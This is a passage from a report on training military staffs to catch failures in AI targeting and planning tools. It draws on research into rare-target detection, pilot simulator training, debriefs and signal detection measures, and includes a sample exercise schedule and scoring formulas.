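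*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one but were no worse at telling targets from other objects. Radiologists and airport screeners did not differ reliably from novices. The true effect may be smaller than the average, because small studies tended to report larger effects and the researchers could get usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons.

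Most of the rare targets in these experiments appeared in 2 to 5 percent of images, close to the error rates in the examples above. But checking a recommendation requires reasoning as well as looking, so the figures may not apply directly to a headquarters. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* also notes that in some circumstances people miss rare targets because they get into the habit of pressing the "absent" button too quickly. A staff officer who clicks "approve" forty times in an afternoon may form a similar habit.

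Caruso and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether feedback changes the effect. People who learned after every image whether they had been right became even less willing to report rare targets, probably because most of this feedback confirmed that there had been nothing to find. In an exercise, a controller who confirms every sound recommendation could have the same effect on a staff. It may be better to go through the results together at the end of a work period, but the evidence on delayed feedback comes from a single publication.

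### Short periods with many errors

Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found that trained screeners miss rare targets too. According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, they gave the screeners five sets of bag X-rays, and weapons and bombs were rare in every set except the fourth. The screeners found more of them in the fourth set and continued to do better in the fifth, when the threats were rare again.

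This suggests that a short period with many failures could prepare a staff for a longer one with few, but it may also cause them to overcorrect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier experiments that tried seven ways to improve the detection of rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also led people to report more targets that were not there.

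The organisers can also scatter the extra failures through normal work. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to search for a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in 10 percent of the 250 ordinary displays. The researchers added 50 displays with feedback, either in one block or scattered among the others. Both arrangements helped the students find more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, by about the same amount, and neither increased false alarms.

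In a second experiment, 160 students searched for either a T or an O. When all the extra displays contained the same letter, the students became better at finding that letter but no better at finding the other one. In a third experiment, the researchers tracked 32 students' eye movements. The students looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often in the extra displays, but they did not examine more of the display overall.

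The tasks are very different from planning a campaign, but the pattern matches the one from Berlin. Organisers who add extra failures should therefore spread them across the tool's important functions.

### What airports learned from planting threats

Many airports already plant simulated threats in screeners' real work. Threat image projection software inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. When the screener reports it, the software reveals that the threat was fictional. Airports use the results to find screeners who need more training. Under European Union rules, screeners who miss too many of these images must pass a test before they resume screening.

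For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate 600 of these images. Screeners at the airport normally detected 88 percent of the planted threats, but some of the images may have been too easy. After the researchers adjusted for how they had chosen the sample, 34 percent of the images contained a visible flaw or showed an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65 percent of the images where the software placed the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8 percent of those where it placed the threat in a bag. Screeners who learn to recognise such flaws could score well without getting better at finding real weapons.

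Planted errors in an exercise can have similar giveaways. For example, every false record might have round-number coordinates, or an observer might always walk over to the desk just before one appears. To test for this, the organisers can show a few officers equal numbers of planted errors and genuine ones from the same tool, and ask which are which. If the officers are right much more than half the time, the planted errors need more work.

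A headquarters could also plant errors between exercises, as long as it works on a copy of its data, but it should first compare the cost with that of a second reviewer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve detection over having two people read each image.

### Predictable drills and real surprises

Whether people can handle a failure also depends on how predictable their practice was. Steve Casner, a NASA psychologist, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested this in 2013 with 18 Boeing 747 pilots. All 18 responded correctly to emergencies presented as they had been in training. The researchers then presented the same emergencies in unfamiliar ways, and the pilots often struggled or made critical errors, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015). Geven said this was because ordinary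 drills give pilots no practice in recognising the many forms an emergency can take.

A headquarters drill can have the same weakness. If the targeting tool always fails at ten in the morning because of an old image, a staff can pass the drill without learning to recognise a failure. But the 747 pilots had all trained in the usual way, so their results show the limits of predictable drills, not that varied ones work better.

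In 2018, Dutch researchers published an experiment that compared predictable and unpredictable practice. Twenty airline pilots each flew 14 short simulator runs in a light twin-propeller aircraft that was largely unfamiliar to them. All of them practised handling engine failures and a rudder failure. Ten pilots knew which failure was coming and how to respond, and they repeated each type several times in a row. For the other ten, the researchers mixed the types of failure and varied the timing, the wind and the side affected. These pilots knew only that something would go wrong. After their first run with each failure, the researchers told them what it had been and how to handle it before they flew again.

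In the main test, one engine gradually lost power and the rudder later lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised both problems separately but had never faced them together or had to land with them. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Of the other eight in the predictable group, four came down elsewhere and four lost control. Three pilots in that group added power when they could no longer stop the aircraft rolling, which made the problem worse.

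The researchers also tested the pilots on a false airspeed reading, which neither group had practised. The groups did not differ significantly on this test, and their manual flying skills were also similar. Varied practice seems to have helped the pilots apply what they had learned to a new combination of familiar faults, but there was no clear sign that it made them better at handling surprises in general.

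With only ten pilots in each group, the size of the difference is uncertain. The assignment was not fully random, because the researchers moved two instructors and one pilot with extra experience of light aircraft into the predictable group to balance the groups. This is unlikely to explain why that group did worse, but the groups may have differed in other ways. The test also came soon after practice, so it cannot show how long the benefit lasts.

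During practice, the pilots who faced varied failures took longer to identify what was wrong. An exercise director who judged the training by how smoothly sessions went might therefore have preferred the predictable version, even though it left pilots much less able to land.

### Choosing what to announce and when to strike

The organisers can announce each failure, say only that failures will occur, or say nothing. Announcing a failure is useful when teaching a response for the first time, but it gives no practice in noticing failures. Saying nothing gains little, since the staff will guess what is happening once they find the first planted error, and some officers may resent the deception. A general warning is a good compromise for most of the exercise. It doesn't give much away, since most of the Berlin students who had only a warning missed the first unreported fault.

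Trainees also need an honest account of how reliable the real tool is. In experiments, people reported rare targets more often when researchers told them they had missed more than they really had. In one study that Caruso and colleagues review, this exaggerated feedback made people too ready to report a tumour. Organisers could mislead a commander in the same way, but the commander would then go to war with a false idea of the tool's reliability. A better briefing might read: "Some of your tools will give wrong or incomplete answers. We have planted more errors than you should expect in service, and before the last day we will give you the real error rates."

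Organisers can fix the number of failures in each period and choose their times at random, excluding any that would leave the staff no time to respond. A fixed timetable is easy to organise but soon becomes predictable, while fully random timing might put all the failures in one hour or place one too late for anyone to act on it. The organisers should keep the number of failures secret, because a staff that knows a period contains three errors can stop checking once it has found the third.

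War often produces several failures at once, as it did for the crew that shot down the Tornado. But a staff that meets such a combination on the first morning may be unable to tell which fault caused which symptom, and the observers may not know either. *Startle Effect Management*, a report by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) for the European aviation regulator, warns that scenarios with multiple malfunctions can draw too much attention to technical details. The researchers wanted pilots to concentrate on managing stress in an unclear situation. The Dutch landing experiment suggests that it is reasonable to practise each fault separately and combine the faults later.

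A gradual sequence also makes training less likely to increase trainees' anxiety. The NLR researchers warn that a pilot who has had bad experiences in training may react more strongly to the same alarm in flight. If a staff fails badly at its first exercise with a faulty tool, the organisers should give it an easier case of the same kind before moving on. They should still vary the details because, as the report also notes, almost anything can surprise a crew, and training for one specific event will not prepare it for the next.

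The NLR researchers tested their own training with 40 volunteer KLM airline pilots. A classroom lesson followed by simulator coaching worked better than the lesson alone, although the researchers thought the pilots would need more repetition, so an exercise once a year is unlikely to be enough.

### A sample schedule for three days

The schedule below is for an air operations staff whose planning and targeting tool is wrong about 5 percent of the time in service. It uses failures that scored highly in the earlier ranking, adds a launcher that the tool fails to report, and includes periods when everything works.

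| Period | What the tool produces | What the trainees know | What they practise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, morning | Nothing, because a white card has declared it unavailable | The tool is off | Planning routes and checking targets by hand |
| Day 1, early afternoon | 20 routes and supply estimates, all correct | The tool is working normally | Using sound output without unnecessary checks |
| Day 1, late afternoon | 20 target records, 2 of them outdated | Some records are outdated, but not which | Finding one kind of fault, which exercise control explains at the end of the period |
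| Day 2, morning | 20 target records, 3 of them outdated, and no alert for one launcher that a patrol has reported | Failures may occur | Finding a familiar fault in new forms, and noticing what the tool has left out |
| Day 2, early afternoon | 20 recommendations, 4 of them wrong because partial jamming delays data and 1 because of an old image | Failures may occur | Telling two causes apart while continuing the mission |
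| Day 2, late afternoon | 20 recommendations, all correct, including one that contradicts what the staff expects | Failures may occur, although data is arriving on time again | Testing the tool and then returning to it |
| Day 3 | 10 target records, 1 of them outdated, and 30 routes and supply estimates, 1 of them wrong | The real tool's error rates for each kind of output | Working at a realistic pace and error rate |

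Over the first two days, 10 of the 100 outputs are wrong, twice the error rate in service. The rate rises to 25 percent during the jamming, which is high enough to persuade a trainee that every route needs checking, so the next period contains no errors. If the staff is still rechecking everything an hour after the data has recovered, observers have a sign of overcorrection, and exercise control can discuss with the staff which outputs the jamming did and did not affect.

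When the tool correctly contradicts the staff, the exercise should include evidence for its recommendation that the staff can find. For example, the tool might advise against using a bridge that everyone regards as safe, and an engineer's report might confirm that the bridge is damaged. A staff that has spent the day catching the tool's mistakes will be tempted to treat this advice as another mistake.

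On the third day, the staff should check all ten target records, because a mistake could kill people. They should accept most of the 30 routes and supply estimates and check a few at random. Only one of the 30 contains an error, so the staff may well miss it. An assessor should not automatically mark this as a failure, since checking all 30 might have taken more time than was lost to the error. The judgement would be different if the staff had ignored a warning sign, such as a route over the damaged bridge.

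The two errors on the third day should come at different times, and the staff shouldn't know there are only two. If several staffs take the same exercise, the organisers should change the places and units involved so that one staff cannot pass the answers to the next.

The numbers are starting points, because the schedule combines findings from pilots, students and airport screeners. If a staff finds every error within minutes on the first afternoon, the organisers can make the next ones less obvious. If it finds none, they should repeat the announced case before moving on to unannounced ones. A unit with only one day could drop the jamming and shorten the other periods, but it should keep the manual work at the start and the realistic period at the end.

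## Running the exercise and reviewing it afterwards

On the second morning of the sample schedule, the staff know that their tools may fail, but not when or how. The organisers have to introduce a fault, watch what happens and decide within minutes whether to help if the staff miss it.

### One inject from release to recovery

A corps headquarters has to choose targets for strikes at noon. Its targeting tool normally takes in new reconnaissance reports every morning, but exercise control has withheld the last seven days' reports. The list the tool produces at 09:00 therefore uses week-old data, but it carries today's date because the tool compiled it today.

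Nine of the twelve targets are bridges, bunkers and fixed radars, and are still at their listed locations. Of the other three, a rocket battery has moved, a fuel site is empty, and a relief organisation is handing out food in a warehouse that used to hold ammunition. Each target's detail page gives the date of the latest report, and the imagery team can supply a new picture in ten minutes. The commander has to approve the list by 10:30.

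| Time | In the headquarters | In exercise control |
|---|---|---|
| 08:50 | The staff finish their morning briefing | A controller opens the tool as a user would and confirms that the detail pages show the old dates |
| 09:00 | The list appears on the targeting officer's screen | The controller logs the release and who can see the list |
| 09:12 | A captain copies the targets onto a slide that shows only today's date | An observer notes that the slide leaves out the age of the evidence |
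| 09:20 | The civil affairs desk receives a message about food distribution at the warehouse | The controller logs who opens the message |
| 09:34 | An intelligence sergeant opens the warehouse record and tells her neighbour, "This is a week old" | An observer writes down her words and the time |
| 09:41 | She tells the targeting officer, who asks for a new picture | An observer records that the warning has reached someone who can act on it |
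| 09:51 | The new picture shows civilians queuing outside | The controller confirms that the picture arrived on time |
| 09:58 | The chief of staff has the team check the dates of all twelve targets | An observer records the question that led to the check |
| 10:15 | The commander keeps the fixed targets and demands a picture from the past day for anything that can move | An observer records the decision and the reason for it |
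| 10:27 | The commander approves the nine sound targets | The controller compares the list with the true situation |
| 13:00 | New reports reach the tool again, and the staff check two entries before going back to normal use | An observer records how long the staff take to return to the tool |

This staff did well, but the log shows two weaknesses that the people in the room may have missed. The civil affairs desk knew about the food distribution at 09:20 and told nobody. The captain's slide also left out the one detail that would have shown the commander the problem. If the sergeant had been on leave, the warehouse might have stayed on the list.

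### What to write down

Exercise control needs three records timed by the same clock: what was true, what each person could see, and what each person said or did. *Designing A Generative AI Platform For Tactical Training Of Junior Officers* proposes a similar arrangement for a computer game, in which a game controller holds the true situation, sets what each side learns and when, and records this for each side. The platform has no test results so far, but a headquarters could keep the same kind of records with a spreadsheet and a synchronised clock.

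These records won't show what people thought, so observers have to ask them. In *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making*, Cohen, Freeman and Thompson (1998) paused a naval simulation three times and gave each officer a booklet with five questions. The officers had to judge what an approaching aircraft intended, list other possibilities, defend a judgement they disagreed with, name the evidence against a judgement, and describe what they would do next.

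Three questions, taking two minutes in total, could be enough for a headquarters: Which target are you least sure of? What evidence counts against it? What did you tell anyone about it? Observers should ask after the commander has decided, because a question about weak evidence at 09:30 would prompt everyone to look for some. They should also ask after periods without a planted fault, so that staff can't infer a fault from the appearance of the booklet.

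### When exercise control should step in

The organisers should agree beforehand on what would make them intervene. They should intervene immediately if exercise data reaches a live system, or if the inject breaks, for example because the imagery team can't deliver the picture the staff need. Otherwise, they should give the staff time to struggle.

If nobody has noticed the old data by 10:00, exercise control can release a stronger cue, such as a call from the relief organisation asking for a safe route to the warehouse. At 10:20, an officer playing the higher headquarters can ask how recent the evidence is. The log should show which cue worked, because a staff that finds the fault after a direct question might not have found it without one.

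If the commander still approves all twelve targets, the simulation should carry out the strikes and deliver a report of dead civilians soon afterwards. Exercise control explains the fault at the end of that work period.

Research on error management training gives some support for letting people fail in this way. Trainers using this method encourage learners to explore a task, make mistakes and treat them as useful. Keith and Frese (2008) combined 24 studies with 2,183 participants and found an average advantage of 0.44 standard deviations over other training. If scores follow a bell curve, the average learner trained this way would outperform about 67 percent of the comparison group. The advantage was 0.80 standard deviations on tasks that differed in structure from the practice tasks, but only 0.20 on similar ones.

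That pattern is encouraging, since a real failure will rarely match the one in the exercise. But in most of the studies people were learning to use software, where a mistake usually shows on the screen. A staff that bombs the wrong building in a simulation sees nothing unusual unless exercise control shows it the result. The learners in those studies also made the errors themselves, while in these exercises the tool makes the first mistake.

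Observers have a harder time with a sergeant who notices the old date and keeps quiet, because in the records her staff looks the same as one in which nobody noticed. The written questions or an observer sitting near her may reveal the difference. Exercise control should not announce what she knows, but the officer playing the higher headquarters can give her an easy opening by asking the whole staff how old the evidence is. If she still says nothing, the observer should ask her privately before the review what held her back. She may have assumed that the targeting officer already knew, or she may have corrected him last month and regretted it.

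A staff can also overreact by abandoning the tool after finding the first bad target. That may be reasonable for half an hour, while nobody knows how far the fault extends. Exercise control should let the staff continue by hand and record how many of the nine sound targets are ready by 10:30. It shouldn't order the staff back to the tool, because deciding how far to rely on it is part of the commander's task. It can have the higher headquarters ask which outputs the fault affects, and later announce that new reports are arriving. If the staff still refuses to use the tool in the afternoon, the review should examine why.

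### How a wrong call helped Apollo 11's controllers

NASA's flight controllers overreacted to a computer alarm in a simulation, and correcting that mistake helped them two weeks later. On 5 July 1969, eleven days before Apollo 11's launch, the simulation supervisor Richard Koos triggered an alarm during a practice Moon landing. Steve Bales, the guidance officer, could not work out what it meant and called off the landing, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Troubleshooting 101 (1201 actually, and 1202 too)*. Jack Garman, an engineer who supported Bales from a back room, had suggested testing the controllers on such codes, Defense Media Network reports.

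In the review, Gene Kranz, the flight director, was angry with the simulation team for causing an abort so close to the real flight, Garman recalled in History Answers' *By jove, we actually did it*. The team replied that the controllers were supposed to recover from the alarm. Koos reprimanded Kranz and Bales and put the controllers through four more hours of alarm training the next day. Kranz then had Bales and Garman go through every possible computer alarm and decide which ones required an abort, according to Monash Lens' *Koos control* (2019). Garman wrote the list by hand and kept it under the glass of his console.

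Accounts differ on whether the simulated alarm was 1201 or 1202, but the two are closely related. Adler (1998), who helped program the lander's computer, explains in *Apollo 11 Program Alarms* that it had seven small blocks of working memory for the jobs it was running and five larger blocks for jobs that needed more space. Alarm 1202 meant the computer had no free small blocks, and 1201 meant it had no free large ones.

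During the real landing on 20 July, wrongly set radar switches filled the computer's memory with jobs to process data that did not exist. Each time the memory ran out, the computer restarted, dropped the radar jobs, and went back to steering the engine and updating the astronauts' display. According to NASA, Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin had never seen the alarm in training. Bales asked Garman about it, who knew from his list that the computer was only temporarily overloaded, and the landing continued.

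The list was reliable because engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had tested the restarts extensively before the flight. The controllers' review could identify what they needed to know, but discussion alone couldn't have produced the answer. After an exercise with an AI tool, a staff may likewise agree to trust the tool's routes whenever reports stop arriving. Someone who knows the software should test that rule before the staff write it down.

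The lesson also didn't reach everyone who needed it. Two other astronauts, Dave Scott and Jim Irwin, had flown the simulated landing on 5 July, so Armstrong and Aldrin were not there for the mistake. While training for an earlier mission, Scott wrote down what he had learned from each simulation debriefing and sent his notes to the controllers, Kranz told the Johnson Space Center Oral History Project (1999). A headquarters that works in shifts could send similar notes to the officers who were asleep during the inject.

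NASA credits Garman's preparation with preventing an abort, and Monash Lens calls Koos the man who made the landing possible. They may be right, but nobody knows what the controllers would have done without the simulation. Engineers who understood the restarts might still have reached Bales in time. People also remember this simulation because the alarm came up again, and they have less reason to retell simulations whose faults never occurred. The real alarm was almost the same as the practised one and came fifteen days later to the same controllers, so their success is little evidence of how well an exercise prepares people for an unfamiliar failure six months later.

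### How much a review improves performance

Better evidence comes from studies that compared people who had a review with people who did not. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013) combined 46 samples with 2,136 participants and found that those who had a review performed better by an average of 0.67 standard deviations, which they estimate is an improvement of about 25 percent. The benefit was similar for individuals and teams, and for simulated and real work. Reviews helped more when their focus matched what the researchers later measured. For example, a team review improved the team's performance more than any one member's. A facilitator and a clear structure also appeared to help.

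Keiser and Arthur (2021) included more studies, 61 of them, covering 3,499 individuals and 915 teams. They found an average advantage of 0.79 across a mix of training outcomes. In an update the following year, they concluded that reviews work especially well when a task is complex and gives people little feedback. Choosing targets from a list fits that description, since a staff can approve a bad target and still think it did well. But few of the studies used decision-making tasks of this kind.

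The averages mainly show that holding a review is better than not holding one. They don't show which questions to ask about a faulty AI tool, and the participants were not commanders using one. They do support protecting review time when an exercise runs late. An hour spent discussing the first five injects is probably more useful than a sixth inject.

### What the review should ask

The facilitator should begin with what people believed at the time and wait a few minutes before revealing the true situation. Once everyone has seen the queue outside the warehouse, the old date will seem obvious, and few people will remember clearly why they ignored it.

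Each participant should also write an answer before the discussion starts. *Accelerating the Development of Adaptive Performance* (Shadrick, Lussier and Fultz, 2007) explains why, based on classes for US Army officers. A student may have thought of only half the important points in a problem, but because the class as a whole mentions nearly all of them, the student can leave believing that he or she did as well as the class. Similarly, if one sergeant in a headquarters noticed something, the eleven officers there could come away believing that they had noticed it too.

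For the target list, the questions might run as follows.

- What did you think the tool's list was based on at 09:15?
- Who first doubted it, and whom did that person tell?
- Who had evidence that the list was wrong, including people who didn't realise that it mattered?
- How did you decide which of the other targets were still sound?
- What did the checking cost, and would it have been worth it if the list had been right?
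- What made it difficult to check or to speak up?
- What will you do differently tomorrow, and who will make sure that it happens?

The question about how much time checking takes helps prevent overcorrection. If the staff answer that everyone should check everything from now on, the facilitator can ask how they would have met the 10:30 deadline. The facilitator should also go through a period in which the tool worked properly and, if there was one, a sound recommendation that the staff wrongly rejected, because reviewing only the failures gives the staff too low an opinion of the tool.

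The last question needs a specific answer, such as "Every target slide shows the date of the newest evidence, and the captain changes the template tonight", because nobody can act on advice as vague as "Be more critical of AI". The organisers can then see in the next inject whether the change helped.

Facilitators tend to find such discussions easier to run than to score. Biggs and Anderson (2025), in *Using Tactical Decision Games as a Cognitive Assessment and Development Tool*, note that experts often judge officers' answers in words rather than numbers, which makes structured feedback difficult. The timed log helps because it records that the civil affairs desk had its message for 38 minutes before the team began checking dates, which is harder to dispute than whether the staff were "alert".

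### Rank and reputation in the room

The sergeant who hesitated at 09:34 may hesitate again in the review. She would have to say, in front of the commander, that the targeting officer approved a list without opening it. She works for the targeting officer, who has a promotion board in the spring. The commander also has something to lose, especially if visitors from a higher headquarters are present.

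Fear of blame can even make a careless team look like a good one. In a 1996 study of nursing teams in two hospitals, Amy Edmondson found, contrary to her expectation, that better-run teams had higher recorded rates of drug errors, apparently because their nurses were more willing to report mistakes. The study covered only eight units, and soldiers may behave differently from nurses. Still, a facilitator who hears no admissions of error should not conclude that there were no errors.

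The commander can do the most to make subordinates willing to admit mistakes. If he opens by saying, "I approved the slide without asking how old the pictures were", a captain can safely admit to having made the slide. Kranz later described the Apollo mistake in similar terms, telling the journalist Jim Clash, "We made a wrong call in simulation." After admitting his own mistake, the commander should speak last on each question, because few subordinates will offer a different account once he has explained what happened.

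A facilitator from outside the chain of command can read out the written answers without names. On a small staff, people may still recognise who wrote them, so the observer should ask respondents beforehand whether they mind. The commander may also need a private talk before the group meets, because an officer who learns of their own serious mistake in front of fifty subordinates is likely to defend it.

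Above all, the organisers should decide whether the exercise is for learning or for assessing officers' performance, and tell the staff which. If the facilitator also writes the officers' performance reports, they are unlikely to trust a promise that they can speak openly. If the exercise has to serve both purposes, different people should lead the discussion and assess the officers, and the assessors should finish their records before the discussion so that honest answers can't lower anyone's score.

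### Practising what to do with a doubt

A review may show that a staff noticed something odd but didn't know what to do next. Cohen and colleagues developed training for this problem from interviews with naval officers about real encounters. In one encounter, an aircraft approached an Aegis cruiser from the direction of Iran, flying low and not answering IFF signals. These signs all fit an attack, but the aircraft was flying too slowly for one.

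The officer responsible for air defence tried to explain why a hostile aircraft would fly so slowly. If the pilot was searching for the ship by eye, he would not fly in a straight line. If he already knew where it was, he would head directly for it. If he was using radar, the ship would detect the signals. The only explanation left was that the pilot meant to fire blind, which seemed unlikely, so the officer held his fire and warned the aircraft with the ship's fire-control radar. The aircraft then switched on its IFF, which identified it as friendly.

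The training turns this habit into an exercise called the crystal ball. The instructor tells officers that an infallible source says their conclusion is wrong, although the evidence is real, and asks them to explain how. Each time they offer an explanation, the instructor rules it out and asks for another. For the warehouse, officers might suggest that the report is old, that the tool has confused two buildings, or that the enemy left empty ammunition boxes as a decoy. Each suggestion gives the staff something to check.

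Officers also learn to keep deliberating only if the delay is an acceptable risk, a mistake would have serious consequences, and the situation is unusual in some way. Otherwise, they should probably act.

Cohen and colleagues tested the training in two trials with 95 officers, who had served an average of 9.5 years. At a Navy school in Newport, 40 officers had 90 minutes of training, while 20 others heard a lecture on problem solving and discussed their jobs. At a postgraduate school in Monterey, 35 officers from all four services had two two-hour sessions, with no comparison group. The accuracy figures below come from the one scenario in each trial where training made a difference.

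| Measure | Newport, comparison group | Newport, trained group | Monterey, before training | Monterey, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces of conflicting evidence found at each pause | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Possible intentions listed at each pause | 3.3 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| Judgements that agreed with the expert's | 43% | 77% | 60% | 81% |

The gain in conflicting evidence is the most convincing result because it appeared in both trials. The small rise in possible intentions at Newport could be due to chance. Accuracy did not change in the other scenario of each trial. One expert, a retired officer who had also designed the scenarios, set the standard. The Monterey officers may have improved partly because they had used the simulator before.

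The booklets asked directly for conflicting evidence, so the trials show only that trained officers could find more of it when asked. The trials did not test whether officers would look for it unprompted when they were busy. The officers also had little chance to disagree with a machine's answer, because the display marked almost every aircraft as unknown.

The training did not seem to make officers indecisive. Their confidence in their preferred judgement rose slightly in both trials, but not by enough to rule out chance. *Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment*, by Cohen, Freeman and colleagues, reports a later Army trial that also found no loss of confidence. These results are useful for exercises with failing AI, where the organisers want officers to question the list and still approve nine targets by 10:30.

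The US Army tried a different approach with Think Like a Commander. Officers watch a few minutes of video about a tactical problem and list what a commander should consider before deciding. An instructor leads a discussion, and the officers then compare their lists with one from a panel of experts. The problems share eight themes, such as treating the enemy as a thinking opponent and keeping the higher commander's purpose in view.

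*Assessment of the Think Like a Commander Training Program* (Shadrick and Lussier, 2004) followed 24 captains through seven problems. The captains identified an average of 6.2 of 16 key points in the first problem and 10.3 in the last, although the time allowed fell from 15 minutes to 3. They scored themselves, but an expert who checked their lists confirmed between 82 and 93 percent of the points they claimed.

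All the captains did the problems in the same order, so the later ones may have been easier, though experts rated them about equally difficult. The researchers had no comparison group and did not test whether the captains thought better in a full exercise. In their 2007 study, Shadrick and colleagues gave three of the problems to 143 officers. Those who had served in Iraq or Afghanistan found 40 percent of the key points, compared with 33 percent for the others. The captains who had taken the training scored higher than captains with combat experience, but the trained captains had coaching, knew the themes and worked on different problems, so the comparison doesn't show that a few hours in a classroom can replace a deployment.

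The method would adapt easily to AI failures. Officers could see a three-minute briefing with an AI-generated target list instead of a general tactical problem, and write down what they would want to know before approving the list. Ten such problems would fit into a day and need no simulation, so a staff could practise them in the week after a poor review.

### Keeping a staff working under stress

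Some staffs know how to question a tool but stop when tired, rushed or startled. In stress exposure training, people first learn how stress is likely to affect them, then practise ways of coping with it, and finally do their task under gradually increasing pressure. Saunders, Driskell and colleagues (1996) combined 37 studies of the closely related method of stress inoculation, with 1,837 participants. The training reduced anxiety and improved performance, with a correlation of about 0.3 between having the training and performing well. In an experiment, Driskell, Johnston and Salas (2001) found that the benefits lasted when people faced a new source of stress or a new task.

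The order of the stages is probably the most useful part for a headquarters. The staff should first practise finding outdated data on a quiet morning, then with a shorter deadline, and only then at three in the morning with the higher headquarters on the phone.

Mike Gillen, an airline captain, tested a much shorter form of preparation for surprise. Jackman (2017), in *Training for Startle*, reports that 40 two-pilot crews from a large US airline flew an emergency in a simulator. About half had been briefed on a fixed first response and had practised it for an hour: point the nose at the horizon, set power to 80 percent, level the wings, and only then analyse the problem and decide what to do. The routine gives the crew something safe to do while their thinking recovers, which can take up to 30 seconds after a strong fright.

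Half the crews faced iced-over speed sensors at high altitude, and the others had a landing-gear warning while low on fuel. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 met the official standard, the crews with the extra practice averaged 3.7 in both emergencies, compared with 2.7 and 2.6 for those without it. All the crews eventually recovered. The pilots were volunteers, and Gillen called for research on how long the benefit lasts.

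A staff could rehearse its own fixed first response. When someone reports that a tool may be wrong, the chief of staff holds any strike that depends on it, states how much time is left, and names one person to find out which other outputs share the fault. Everyone else carries on, so that fifty people don't all investigate the same problem. Nobody has tested this procedure. A headquarters usually has more than 30 seconds to respond, unlike the crew of a falling aircraft, but holding every action would still be dangerous if a missile were on its way.

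## Measuring whether judgement improved

Suppose an air operations staff works through 40 recommendations before its training and another 40, equally difficult, a week afterwards. Each set contains 10 wrong recommendations, and the staff overrides 4 of them the first time and 8 the second. An organiser who counts only caught failures will report that the training doubled the staff's performance. That conclusion changes once the organiser also counts how many of the 30 correct recommendations in each set the staff overrode.

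| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 3 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Correct decisions in total | 31 of 40 | 23 of 40 |

After training, the staff rejected half of the tool's sound advice and made eight more mistakes overall. A count of caught failures doesn't measure this, because a staff could catch all ten failures by rejecting all of the tool's advice.

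An override here means that the staff rejects the tool's recommendation. If the staff checks a sound route and then accepts it, the route counts as accepted, so observers should record checking time separately. Otherwise, a staff could spend three hours rechecking correct fuel figures and still get a perfect score. The tool's omissions also need their own count, since they give the staff nothing to override. Exercise control can record whether the staff reports a launcher that the tool failed to flag, and how often the staff searches for launchers when the tool has missed none.

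### Telling suspicion from discernment

Signal detection theory separates two reasons why a staff might override recommendations more often. Every recommendation gives the staff some impression that something is wrong, for example because a date looks old or a route seems too short. Wrong recommendations usually give a stronger impression than right ones, but not always. The staff overrides a recommendation when the impression passes a threshold. It can therefore catch more errors either by getting better at telling wrong recommendations from right ones or by lowering its threshold.

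The theory has a measure for each. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average impressions that wrong and right recommendations give, in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. (Neither has anything to do with the d and c in the earlier rule for when to check.) *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

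d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of wrong recommendations that the staff overrides, and F is the share of right recommendations that it overrides. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. If d′ is zero, the staff can't tell wrong recommendations from right ones. A positive c means the staff leans towards accepting recommendations, and a negative c means it leans towards overriding them.

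| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.25 − (−1.28) = 1.03 | 0.77 |
| After training | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.84 − 0 = 0.84 | −0.42 |
| A more discerning staff | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12 | 0.22 |

The staff in the example became more suspicious but no better at telling errors from sound recommendations. Its d′ fell from 1.03 to 0.84, while its threshold dropped sharply. The last row shows the result the organisers hoped for, in which the staff catches eight errors and still overrides only three sound recommendations.

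The fall in d′ could easily be due to chance. If the decisions are independent, the 95 percent interval for the change runs from a fall of about 1.6 to a rise of about 1.2. The shift in c is too large to attribute easily to chance, with an interval from about 0.5 to 1.9. An assessor could therefore report with some confidence that the staff became more suspicious, but could report only that there was no sign they became more discerning.

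The formulas fail when a staff catches every error or never overrides sound advice, because z of 1 or 0 is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses a common correction that adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total, so ten out of ten becomes 10.5 out of 11, or 0.95. The assessor should apply the correction to every score or to none, because it also changes ordinary scores slightly. The two values in the example would become 0.98 and 0.75.

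Civilians can also seem to judge AI advice well when they are mostly just reluctant to change their answers. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting faked videos. People kept their first answer 80 percent of the time when it was right and the AI wrongly contradicted it, but they also kept it 66 percent of the time when it was wrong and the AI was right. Those averages correspond to a d′ of only about 0.4.

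### When extra suspicion is worth its cost

The trained staff caught four more wrong recommendations and rejected twelve more right ones. If L is the loss from accepting a wrong recommendation and K is the loss from a needless override, the change pays only when:

4 × L > 12 × K, or L > 3 × K

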